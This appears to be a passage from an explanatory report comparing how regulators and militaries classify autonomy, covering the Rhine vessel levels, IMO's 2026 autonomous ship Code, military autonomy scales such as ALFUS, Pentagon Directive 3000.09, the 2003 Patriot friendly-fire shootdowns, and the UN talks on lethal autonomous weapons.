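Inland vessels provide a useful comparison because they are also ships with crews, but a different authority regulates them. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine sets rules for vessels and their crews on the river. In December 2018, the same month in which IMO's committee confirmed its degrees, the commission adopted levels modelled on those of SAE:

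| Level | What the system does | What the boatmaster does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Warns or intervenes at most | Performs the whole navigation task |
| 1: steering assistance | Steers | Everything else |
| 2: partial | Steers and controls the engine | Everything else |
| 3: conditional | Performs the whole task, including avoiding collisions | Responds to requests and failures |
| 4: high | The same, and performs the fallback | Need not respond |
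| 5: full | The same, without restriction on the conditions | Need not respond |

At Levels 1 to 4, the system works only in particular conditions. The commission's example of Level 4 is a vessel that handles the stretch of canal between two locks but needs a person to take it through the locks. The commission changed "dynamic driving task" to "dynamic navigation tasks" and "driver" to "boatmaster". The most obvious change is that Level 1 covers only steering, while for cars it can cover either steering or speed.

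The Rhine scale has no separate level for remote control, though the commission notes that remote operation may affect the number or qualifications of the crew. A barge that someone steers by hand from an office, with nobody aboard, could therefore be at Level 0 on the Rhine scale and at degree three on the IMO scale. A barge that navigates a canal by itself while its crew sleeps could be at Level 4 on the Rhine scale and at degree one or four on the IMO scale.

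The Rhine commission borrowed a scale designed for cars, even though it also decides how many people a vessel needs. If the constraint on a field determined its scale, we would expect the commission's scale to count crew. The commission may have found a well-known model convenient, or thought that a river, with its narrow channel and two-way traffic, resembles a road. It also wanted a common vocabulary for new projects, whereas IMO wanted to check old treaties. One case can't separate these explanations, but it does show that crewing rules alone don't produce degrees that count crew.

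### What the 2026 Code records

IMO's four degrees do not appear in the new Code's chapters, certificates or annexes, although some press reports describe the Code as organised around them. The closest thing is the definition of a maritime autonomous surface ship, which can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". IMO does not number or divide that variation.

Instead, the Code treats each function separately, even if people aboard perform the others. It relies mainly on four definitions. A "control action" is acquiring information, analysing it, deciding or acting, which matches the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. An "agent" is a human or a piece of software that performs or supervises control actions. A process is "autonomous" if it can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and its makers designed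 and verified it to do so. "Modes of operation" are the conditions under which the ship's functions operate, whether autonomously or remotely, and with or without people aboard.

The Code uses the word "verified", and a ship needs surveys, tests and a certificate before anyone can rely on the description. Under J3016, by contrast, a manufacturer's intention is enough to determine a car's level.

For each mode, the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which agents perform them, which agents supervise them, where the agents are, and which other people and systems take part. The record that accompanies the certificate has a table for this. For the ship in the North Sea, with a master and an engineer as the two people aboard, part of it might read:

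| Voyage phase | Function | Mode | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Collision avoidance | Remote | Operator, ashore | Master, aboard |
| Open sea | Collision avoidance | Autonomous | Software, aboard | Operator, ashore |
| Open sea | Engine control | Autonomous | Software, aboard | Engineer, aboard |

Nobody has to decide which row represents the ship as a whole. This ends the dispute over whether the ship is at degree one, two or four, because the facts behind each answer now have their own places in the table. The drawback is that the record has no short label, so an insurer or a port official can't ask for all ships above a certain degree. Two ships with long tables may also be hard to compare.

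The Code divides navigation into planning the voyage, maintaining awareness of the situation, avoiding collisions and grounding, and following the route, and each part may have a different mode. Software can draw up a voyage plan, but the master should approve it before use, much as a person approves the computer's choice at level 5 of the 1978 list. The software may then follow the route within set deviation limits. It should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the plan, but IMO does not call for human approval of every turn. A single navigation system can therefore be at several levels of the 1978 list at once.

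The definition of an autonomous ship still depends partly on crew. According to the preamble, the Code covers a ship only if its technology augments or replaces functions that onboard crew would otherwise perform, so better automation alone is not enough. This boundary is vague, since an ordinary autopilot also replaces someone at the wheel. In practice the flag state decides, because the Code applies to a ship with autonomous or remote functions only when that state considers compliance with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. Two identical ships under different flags could therefore have different legal descriptions.

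The Code also handles testing better than the road levels do, which put the supervised Uber car in Tempe at Level 4. A ship under test can get a provisional certificate for a limited period and area, and IMO expects extra safeguards during tests, such as modes that differ from those of the final design. If someone has to supervise the software during a trial, the documents should record this. Before the Code was adopted, delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue the certificate, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, but the final text gives the task to the flag state.

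### Limits for the system and limits for the ship

The Code separates the limits of individual systems from those of the ship. Each system has an "operational design domain", the term used for cars, and should be able to detect whether it is still inside it. The ship has an "operational envelope", which covers geography, traffic, weather, connectivity and the division of tasks between people and machines. Rødseth and colleagues had argued for combining operating conditions with the division of tasks in this way, because what a ship can safely do depends partly on who is available to help.

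Having two sets of limits allows the Code to distinguish several kinds of trouble:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Degraded | A system has failed or left its limits, but the ship can stay within its envelope |
| Fallback | The ship can't stay within its envelope and has entered a state that its designers planned |
| Unsafe | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state |

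Suppose the North Sea ship enters fog. Its cameras no longer work as designed, but its radar does, and its approved envelope allows it to continue on radar at a lower speed. The ship is now in a degraded state, which IMO counts as part of normal operation, so its designers and crew have to plan for it. Then the link to Bergen fails. The envelope does not allow the ship to navigate in fog without a person watching, so it has to enter a fallback state, perhaps by moving to shallow water and dropping anchor. If it can't, a contingency plan takes effect, which might involve a tug.

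A car's safe state is usually a stop, but a ship that stops its engine keeps drifting, possibly into a traffic lane or onto rocks. The Code therefore leaves the choice of safe states to each ship's designers, who select one or more in advance, test them, and show that they do not create an intolerable risk. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have several independent safe states available at any time. It should also be possible to drop the anchor remotely or automatically during a fallback.

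IMO's use of "fallback state" in the Code is not entirely consistent. In the chapter on system design, the term describes a system that recovers from a failure and continues at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state under the definitions elsewhere in the Code. A designer who followed the looser wording might report a fallback when the ship had never left its envelope, and the records of two ships would then be hard to compare.

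Throughout the Code, loss of communication can trigger a fallback. The link should survive any single failure, and the ship's documents should describe the link's bandwidth, delay and reliability. If intruders compromise a control centre, the ship should isolate itself from that centre and either enter a fallback state or be controlled from elsewhere, possibly from on board. According to IMO, some delegates still thought the Code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity and network management. A ship without a crew depends on communications much as a low-orbit satellite does, so crewing and contact are no longer separate constraints.

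### Taking over from the software

The Code says a person should be able to override automatic or remote navigation immediately, using simple controls that are independent of the system they replace. This ensures that the command gets through, but the person may still not understand what the ship is doing. The Code therefore also says that crew and remote operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take responsibility.

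It gives no figure for ample time. A single figure for all ships would make little sense, since the time available in a harbour is much shorter than in mid-ocean. But IMO could have required each ship to record its own figure for each mode, as the European space standard does for each mission. The form has no column for this, though Rødseth's two times would have fitted in one.

Another provision is harder to satisfy. It says that crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. The laboratory experiments on breakdowns give some reason to doubt that people can do this. No training can guarantee a risk-free takeover, and the fallback states exist partly because people sometimes fail to take over. Elsewhere in the Code, IMO acknowledges human limits by saying that watchkeeping duties should be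 designed to keep operators attentive and that crewing levels should account for fatigue.

This provision also rules out AL 6, the highest level in the Lloyd's Register scheme, at which a ship makes and carries out all its decisions without supervision. Under the Code, a ship must always have people who can understand what its systems are doing, supervise them and intervene. A ship at IMO's old degree four could comply only if someone remained in charge of it, and the definition of that degree doesn't mention anyone in charge.

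### One master, possibly ashore

Every ship under the Code has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and in every mode. The master may change during a voyage, but a ship may have only one master and one controlling location at a time. A ship crossing the Pacific could have masters in Rotterdam, Singapore and Vancouver working successive eight-hour shifts. At each handover, the new master needs enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation.

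Under the Code, the master may work ashore if nobody is aboard. If anyone is aboard, crew or not, the master should be there to protect them. In the North Sea example, one of the two people aboard should therefore be the master, even though the operator in Bergen supervises navigation. The Code still allows people ashore to perform functions on such a ship. Degree two also combined control from shore with seafarers aboard, but it did not specify who was in command.

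Taken literally, the rule means that the master should be physically present on a crewless ship as soon as it takes a survivor aboard. Such a ship still has a duty to rescue people in distress, and the Code expects it to accommodate them and give them a way to talk to the control centre. IMO can hardly have intended to require a master on board in this case. It probably had crew, technicians and passengers in mind, but the text doesn't make an exception for survivors.

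Making one person responsible also does not settle how much that person decides. A master ashore may approve the voyage plan and later learn that the software failed to notice a fishing boat. The Code makes this master responsible for the ship's safety, but it does not settle who pays compensation. It does help investigators find out what happened, because it says the ship should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operations, including automatic decisions and remote commands. Software should also be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it.

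### Crew lists for offices

Under the Code, a ship still has a minimum safe manning document, and so does any shore centre that operates it. The documents should specify whether someone aboard or a remote operator fills each role, and should take account of normal operation, fallback and emergencies. A ship that needs few people in good weather may therefore need more on duty in case a system fails.

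Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as STCW requires, with additional training in remote work. IMO uses the treaty's old wording about the bridge so that the watchkeeping rules can apply to a remote control centre. A flag state may treat the centre as a place directly associated with the bridge or as part of the machinery space. A directly associated place, which in 1978 meant something like the chartroom next door, can now be a building in another country.

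The watch may be kept ashore, or crew and remote operators may share it as long as it is clear who is responsible for what. The Code has no separate section on lookout, but a ship must still comply with the collision regulations, and its navigation system should continuously monitor and analyse the surroundings. Whether cameras and microphones count as a lookout "by sight and hearing" depends on how those regulations are interpreted, and the Code does not change them.

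One centre may operate several ships, but it needs a manning document for each and a watch plan that every flag state involved has approved. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review of its assumptions. Alarms should be organised by ship, and operators should be able to pass one ship's alarms to a colleague. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator and does not make clear whether one person may be master of two ships at once. Both questions matter a great deal commercially, because replacing six people aboard with six people in an office saves less than having those six run ten ships.

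### Two vessels in service

A ship described as autonomous may still carry a crew. The best-known autonomous ship, *Yara Birkeland*, is an 80-metre electric container ship built to carry fertiliser along a short stretch of the Norwegian coast. News reports have long called it the world's first autonomous container ship, but it had a crew aboard when it began commercial voyages in 2022. Its owner planned to reduce and eventually remove that crew as the technology gained approval. Because seafarers were aboard operating the ship, it was at IMO's degree one.

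In the same year, the 12-metre survey vessel *Maxlimer* mapped the seabed around the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano after its eruption, with nobody aboard. Operators at the British company SEA-KIT controlled it by satellite from Tollesbury, a village in Essex about 16,000 kilometres away. That is degree three, although people still planned and directed the vessel's work. On the Lloyd's Register scale, the two vessels might be much closer together, or even in the opposite order if *Yara Birkeland*'s software made more of the decisions.

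The Code mainly covers cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS, which generally means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. *Maxlimer* falls outside that scope because it is too small, and *Yara Birkeland* because it sails within Norway. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. Early experience with crewless operation comes largely from small boats and domestic routes, so it may not transfer well to a large cargo ship in mid-ocean.

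IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) reports that few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated, but that a growing number of trials have succeeded. Japan told the committee about tests with four vessels and two control centres, meant to prepare for commercial use.

### Voluntary rules until at least 2032

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. IMO phrased nearly all of its provisions with "should", and governments can use other approval procedures instead. Ships that use the Code must still comply with SOLAS and the other binding treaties, except where a flag state accepts an exemption or an equivalent arrangement.

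A binding version is supposed to follow, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO reports that several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target of adoption in 2030. One Sea, an industry association, asked for strict deadlines so that the binding code would not be late, while some delegates warned against putting the date ahead of the quality of the rules.

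Before then, governments and companies are to report how the voluntary Code works in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee agreed to this phase in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to draft a framework, so the committee left it to the next session, on 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The draft tasks for that session include choosing the data that ships will report. If those data include how long operators take to understand a problem and take control, the binding code could set a number for "ample time".

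## The military: capability scales for vehicles, separate categories for weapons

The 2026 ship code does not apply to warships, so navies need another way to describe how far a crewless patrol boat acts alone. Military classifications are of two kinds. Engineers rated how much an uncrewed vehicle can do without help, while policymakers and diplomats asked whether a person or a machine selects what a weapon attacks. An unarmed drone that plans its own flights can therefore rank high on a vehicle scale without being an autonomous weapon, and autonomous weapons can include machines that aren't vehicles, such as a gun on a ship's deck.

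### Autonomous Control Levels

Around 2000, the US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to set goals for its work on uncrewed aircraft and needed a way to tell whether it had met them. Bruce Clough, an engineer there, described the result in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). The Autonomous Control Levels run from 0 to 10:

| Level | Name | Roughly what the aircraft can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted | A pilot elsewhere flies it |
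| 1 | Preplanned mission | Flies a route loaded before take-off |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Detects its own faults and accepts a new plan in flight |
| 3 | Robust response | Judges how serious a fault is, compensates, and goes home if it has to |
| 4 | Adaptive vehicle | Replans its own path when events require it |
| 5 | Coordination | Carries out a plan assigned to a group and avoids collisions |
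| 6 | Cooperation | Plans paths jointly with the group to reach an assigned goal |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Predicts enemy movements over a short period |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infers enemy tactics and chooses targets of opportunity |
| 9 | Swarm cognizance | Achieves strategic goals as part of an unsupervised group |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Needs little guidance to do its job |

Clough described each level under the headings observe, orient, decide and act, which NASA's engineers also used in their method a year later. To rate an aircraft, an evaluator chooses the description under each heading that fits it best.

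Suppose a reconnaissance drone's tail controls begin to fail. At level 2 it detects the problem, and people on the ground send it a new plan. At level 3 it adjusts its remaining controls to stay in the air, works out whether it can still do the job, and returns to base if it can't. At level 4 it can also find a new path by itself and carry on.

The ability needed to reach a higher level changes along the scale. Up to level 4, an aircraft mostly needs to handle faults and routes. Levels 5 and 6 require working with other aircraft, and levels 7 and above require understanding the enemy. A lone aircraft with excellent software could therefore be stuck at level 4, while a group of cheap drones that coordinate their flights might reach level 5.

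The scale has no heading for who monitors the aircraft, how quickly that person could intervene, or who is responsible for the result. It lists choosing targets at level 8 as just another ability, alongside planning tasks with the group. That is reasonable for a research scale, but a laboratory could record giving the aircraft a decision to attack as ordinary technical progress.

### Three scores in ALFUS

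Clough's levels also leave out the difficulty of the job. A drone that replans its path over an empty desert and one that does so between buildings could both be at level 4. From 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coordinated a working group on a fuller method, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). The group's leader, Hui-Min Huang, and colleagues wrote that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity" (quoted in Pittman, 2024, *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*).

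ALFUS scores a machine on three axes:

- **Mission complexity** includes the number of subtasks, the decisions they require and the coordination between them.
- **Environmental difficulty** includes terrain, obstacles, moving objects, weather and interference with signals.
- **Independence from humans** includes how often people interact with the machine, how long they spend planning for it and how heavy their workload is.

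An evaluator breaks the mission into tasks and subtasks, scores the subtasks, and combines those scores, usually as weighted averages, into one score for each axis. The evaluator can then merge the three axis scores into a single level from 0 to 10.

The final step causes trouble. Take a robot that carries boxes along a marked corridor for days without help, and another that searches rubble for survivors while an operator often assists it. The scores below are invented for illustration:

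| Robot | Mission | Environment | Independence | Equal weights | 70% weight on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box carrier | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Rubble searcher | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |

The rubble searcher is more autonomous if all the axes have equal weight, but the box carrier is more autonomous if independence counts for 70% and the other axes for 15% each. ALFUS did not supply weights that everyone accepted, so two honest evaluators could rank the robots in opposite orders. Comparing the leak-finder with the valve-turner raised the same problem, and dividing the score into more parts did not solve it.

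The axes also affect one another. Rubble makes the search more complex, so it can raise two scores, and it lowers the third because the robot asks for help more often. The evaluator needs data on every subtask and has to decide where one subtask ends and the next begins. This is a lot of work for a large mission, and the meaning of the resulting number depends on the weights.

Pittman describes a later attempt to simplify the measurement, a 2021 method by Meakin. It compares how often a machine's environment changes with how often a supervisor interacts with the machine, and maps the result to the independence axis of ALFUS. If the environment changes 200 times and the supervisor steps in 30 times, the machine has handled 170 of the 200 changes alone, which scores 8.5 on a ten-point scale. Like Kugele and colleagues' α, the method counts a slight correction as heavily as a new mission.

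Pittman's main complaint is that all these methods require knowing a machine's goals and mission, so they work only during design or testing. A soldier who encounters an unfamiliar drone knows neither. Pittman therefore proposes comparing the drone's observed actions with a table of what a human operator would do. The more edits it takes to turn one sequence of actions into the other, the higher the drone's level of autonomy. The proposal is still theoretical, and one weakness is that a fully autonomous machine that flew exactly as a person would fly it would get the lowest level.

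*A review of robotics taxonomies in terms of form and structure* (Redfield, 2021) found the field's classifications "deeply fragmented". Redfield, who works at the US Naval Research Laboratory, wants descriptions of tasks and their context good enough for one laboratory to reproduce another's experiment. ALFUS was right to record the mission and the environment for that purpose. Its three separate scores are more informative than the level it can produce from them.

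### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

In July 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The task force had reviewed the Pentagon's own studies of autonomy levels and judged them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It recommended that the Pentagon stop trying to define autonomy levels.

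The task force thought levels focused attention on the computer, when the result depended on how the computer and its operators worked together. Levels also implied that a vehicle stays at one grade for a whole mission. A drone may take off automatically, follow a person's directions during a search and then fly home by itself after losing its link, so a single level can't describe the whole mission well. The task force also held that people supervise every system to some degree, and that "fully autonomous" therefore does not describe any real machine.

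Its replacement was a framework with three views of the same system. For a surveillance drone, designers would first ask what each person in the chain of command needs to decide, from the sensor operator to the mission commander. They would then ask how the division of work changes during the mission, including in an emergency. Finally, they would examine the trade-offs, such as between an efficient plan and one that still works when something unexpected happens. Another trade-off is that software that lets one operator fly four drones may reduce the number of pilots needed by three but also produce four times as much video for analysts to watch.

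Bradshaw and colleagues were harsher the following year, arguing, in Pittman's summary, that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. The task force's framework avoids the problems it identified, but it guides a design discussion and doesn't produce a result that an official could put in a contract or regulation. Two teams could follow it carefully and still produce descriptions that can't be compared.

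The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU countries, recommends a common taxonomy based on "autonomy as a function", so that a system can be classed as fully autonomous for some tasks and supervised for others. It also wants to classify systems by mission and environment. A shared vocabulary would help uncrewed military vehicles work with civilian traffic management, and help companies sell the same technology to military and civilian customers.

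The agency's outline resembles the table of functions in the 2026 ship code but is much less specific. The agency gives "supervised", "collaborative" and "fully autonomous" as examples of how a function might operate, but these terms need definitions before two countries can apply them in the same way. The agency also expects its taxonomy to make clear who is responsible. A list of functions can show that software chose the route, but someone still has to decide whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer is responsible for that choice.

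### Who selects the target

The Pentagon had already separated responsibility for attacks from the general capability of vehicles. In November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board report, it issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted it, reviewed its successor in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three terms:

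- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous one whose operator can intervene and stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs.

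Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, so the three categories are not successive levels. The main division depends on whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous missile may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target. However many of these functions it performs, it remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides what to attack.

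The threshold between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular column of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. If an operator launches a missile at six tanks on a certain road, the missile is semi-autonomous even if it selects which of the six to hit. The same missile, with the same sensors and software, is autonomous if the operator launches it to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley.

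Procedures can also keep a weapon in the semi-autonomous category. Some "fire and forget" missiles search for a target only after launch and may lock on to whatever they find. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when the search begins. If a bus drives into view and the missile hits it, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what people intended. J3016 also bases its levels on intention, and it shares the weakness that a mistaken or dishonest description of the intended use puts the machine in the wrong category.

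Supervision, by contrast, depends on time. A weapon is operator-supervised only if the operator can stop the attack before unacceptable damage occurs, so a stop button alone is not enough. This is close to the condition that Rødseth and colleagues proposed for ships, that the machine can wait longer than the person needs to respond. But the Pentagon does not require anyone to write down how long the operator has or needs, and what counts as "unacceptable" is a matter of judgment.

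The directive leaves out cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and all unarmed vehicles. It would not cover an unarmed swarm, even one near the top of Clough's scale. The omission of mines is stranger, since a mine attacks whatever sets it off without a person choosing the target. The Pentagon's categories determine which weapons go through a particular approval procedure, so they are not a complete list of the machines that apply force without a person's decision.

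### Exemptions and senior review

Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

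Before development, they check that the design allows people to exercise judgment, that the weapon will keep its attacks within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions, and that it accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. They also require a preliminary legal review and plans for testing. Before the weapon enters service, they check that it has been tested realistically against an enemy's possible countermeasures, that operators are trained and understand its controls, and that the legal review is complete.

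Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel;
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

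A few invented cases show how the exemptions work:

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone whose operator picks each truck | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| The same gun, set to fire at people approaching the ship | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Munition that searches an area for any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes |
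| Jammer that selects and disables enemy drones by itself | Autonomous | No |

The gun has the same software and the same sailor at the stop button in both cases, but its category changes because the target is different. An autonomy scale could not distinguish the two cases, since the gun is equally autonomous in both. The Pentagon sorts weapons by a combination of who selects the target, what the target is, whether the use is defensive and what kind of force is involved.

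An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, environment, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. J3016 has no equivalent to this review, because a car's manufacturer decides for itself whether an update changes the level.

It is hard to tell how much difference the review makes. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 text revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. It also cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which said the service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. Human Rights Watch reported that when it asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The review may have discouraged weak proposals, or programmes may have stayed within the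 exemptions to avoid it, and outsiders cannot tell which.

The revision made the procedure easier to follow. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group that advises programmes on whether they need a review, but it set no major new limits. The 2023 text also replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the main definition, but this changed little because it still defines an operator as a person.

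By mid-2026, the Pentagon was pressing ahead with AI in weapons while people again disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a step towards legislation, though a committee vote does not amend a Pentagon directive.

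### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Despite the word "levels", the Pentagon has no numbered scale of judgment and no minimum.

The phrase also doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons that no fixed amount of judgment suits every situation. In its view, a commander can exercise judgment in advance by choosing the weapon, the area, the time and the type of target. For example, a commander who sends a munition to search an empty stretch of sea for warships for ten minutes has made all four choices before it finds one.

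The argument is weaker over a town, where a lot can change in ten minutes. If a family drives into the area after launch, the commander's judgment did not account for them. The requirement to limit attacks in time and space helps, since a smaller area and a shorter search make such changes less likely. But the officials who review a weapon have to decide how small the area and how short the search must be, and they can reach different answers for similar weapons without breaking any rule.

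Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which suggests more involvement at the time of the attack. That phrase would also need a definition. A person with two seconds to approve a machine's proposal is formally in control, but may understand less than a commander who spent an hour deciding where to send the munition.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents involving the Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a person's approval may be a weak safeguard. Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. It can recommend a launch to its crew or, in automatic mode, fire without a separate command.

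On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the aircraft did not answer Patriot's electronic query. The battery also had limited information from other units because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States.

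The crew had at most about a minute to decide. They had trained to recognise standard threats rather than false alarms, and what they saw matched a threat. If they were right and did nothing, the missile might kill them, so they launched.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution, and an officer then ordered them to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

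On the 1978 list, the first accident resembles level 5, where the machine acts after a person approves, and the second resembles level 6, where it acts unless someone stops it. Friendly aircrew died both times. The crew who shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system whose output they were supposed to check. The crew who shot down the F/A-18 seem not to have intended to launch.

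Drivers in simulators took an average of 2.7 seconds to take control after a warning. That average is a poor guide to how quickly a Patriot crew could intervene, because a driver can look through the windscreen, while the crew had to work out whether a symbol on a screen was wrong with no independent view of the sky.

Patriot crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had recognised all nine but mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so it would have been wrong 82% of the times it recommended firing. Crews who trained on heavy missile attacks would have learned to trust the alarms, because nearly every alarm in those exercises was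 real. The task force concluded that Patriot's operation was too automatic for these conditions and that operators had learned to trust the software.

Patriot also has no obvious safe state. A car can stop and a spacecraft can wait for instructions, but if a Patriot crew holds fire whenever it is unsure, a missile may get through. The 2023 directive acknowledges this in its definition of failure, under which reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level does not mean "never engaging targets".

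An operator-supervised Patriot defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt from senior review today. The exemption makes some sense because such attacks are fast and the targets are machines. But aircraft are machines with people inside, and the crews failed when they had to act quickly. The testing and training requirements still apply, and they are more likely to prevent another such failure than classifying the system as supervised.

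### The Red Cross and the states that want a treaty

Most international discussion has started from a definition close to the American one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also describes autonomous weapon systems as those that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US requires approval for some of these weapons, while the ICRC wants new international law to prohibit those whose effects people can't predict well enough and those that target people.

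The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under strict conditions. The recommendations reproduced by ICRC (2022) include limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of an attack, and on use where civilians are present. They also include supervision that allows people to intervene in time. Most of these are operating limits. The ICRC has not proposed a maximum level of autonomy. Such a maximum would do little to distinguish a gun aimed at missiles from the same gun aimed at people.

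The ICRC's ethical objection is that sensors and software would replace human decisions about life and death. This objection supports the proposed ban on targeting people even if the machines become accurate. Its practical objection is that users of some weapons can't foresee what those weapons will hit, a problem that better engineering could in principle solve. The two objections need different evidence, and a state could accept one and reject the other. ICRC (2026) warned in March that patterns of development and use might soon become difficult to reverse.

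Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had stopped progress towards binding rules at that year's review conference, after eight years of work.

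Support for a treaty has since grown. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text then under discussion. During the November conference it counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument, according to the headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Both figures come from an advocate, and states that support a treaty may still disagree about what it should prohibit.

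Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian article, describes the two camps before the conference. Fifty states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument. The US largely favoured leaving controls to individual states, in line with the existing laws of war.

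The opponents reasonably point out that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that no commander may use a machine to attack civilians. Those laws require people to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the likely harm, but they don't specify how long before an attack a person may make that assessment, or how large an area a machine may then search. A treaty could set these limits, which the directive's word "appropriate" leaves undefined.

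### What governments agreed in 2026

An expert group managed to agree on a draft definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. "Identify" adds little to the Pentagon's definition, in which selecting a target already means identifying it for engagement. The draft's term covers only lethal weapons, while the Pentagon's also includes non-lethal ones.

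The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries involved at 128. Some joined only on conditions. Turkey did so on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Countries that disagree about a ban can more easily accept the same definition when it creates no new legal obligations.

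Negotiators argued about consequences in November, at the convention's seventh review conference in Geneva. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Friday evening the talks had run past their deadline, and *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

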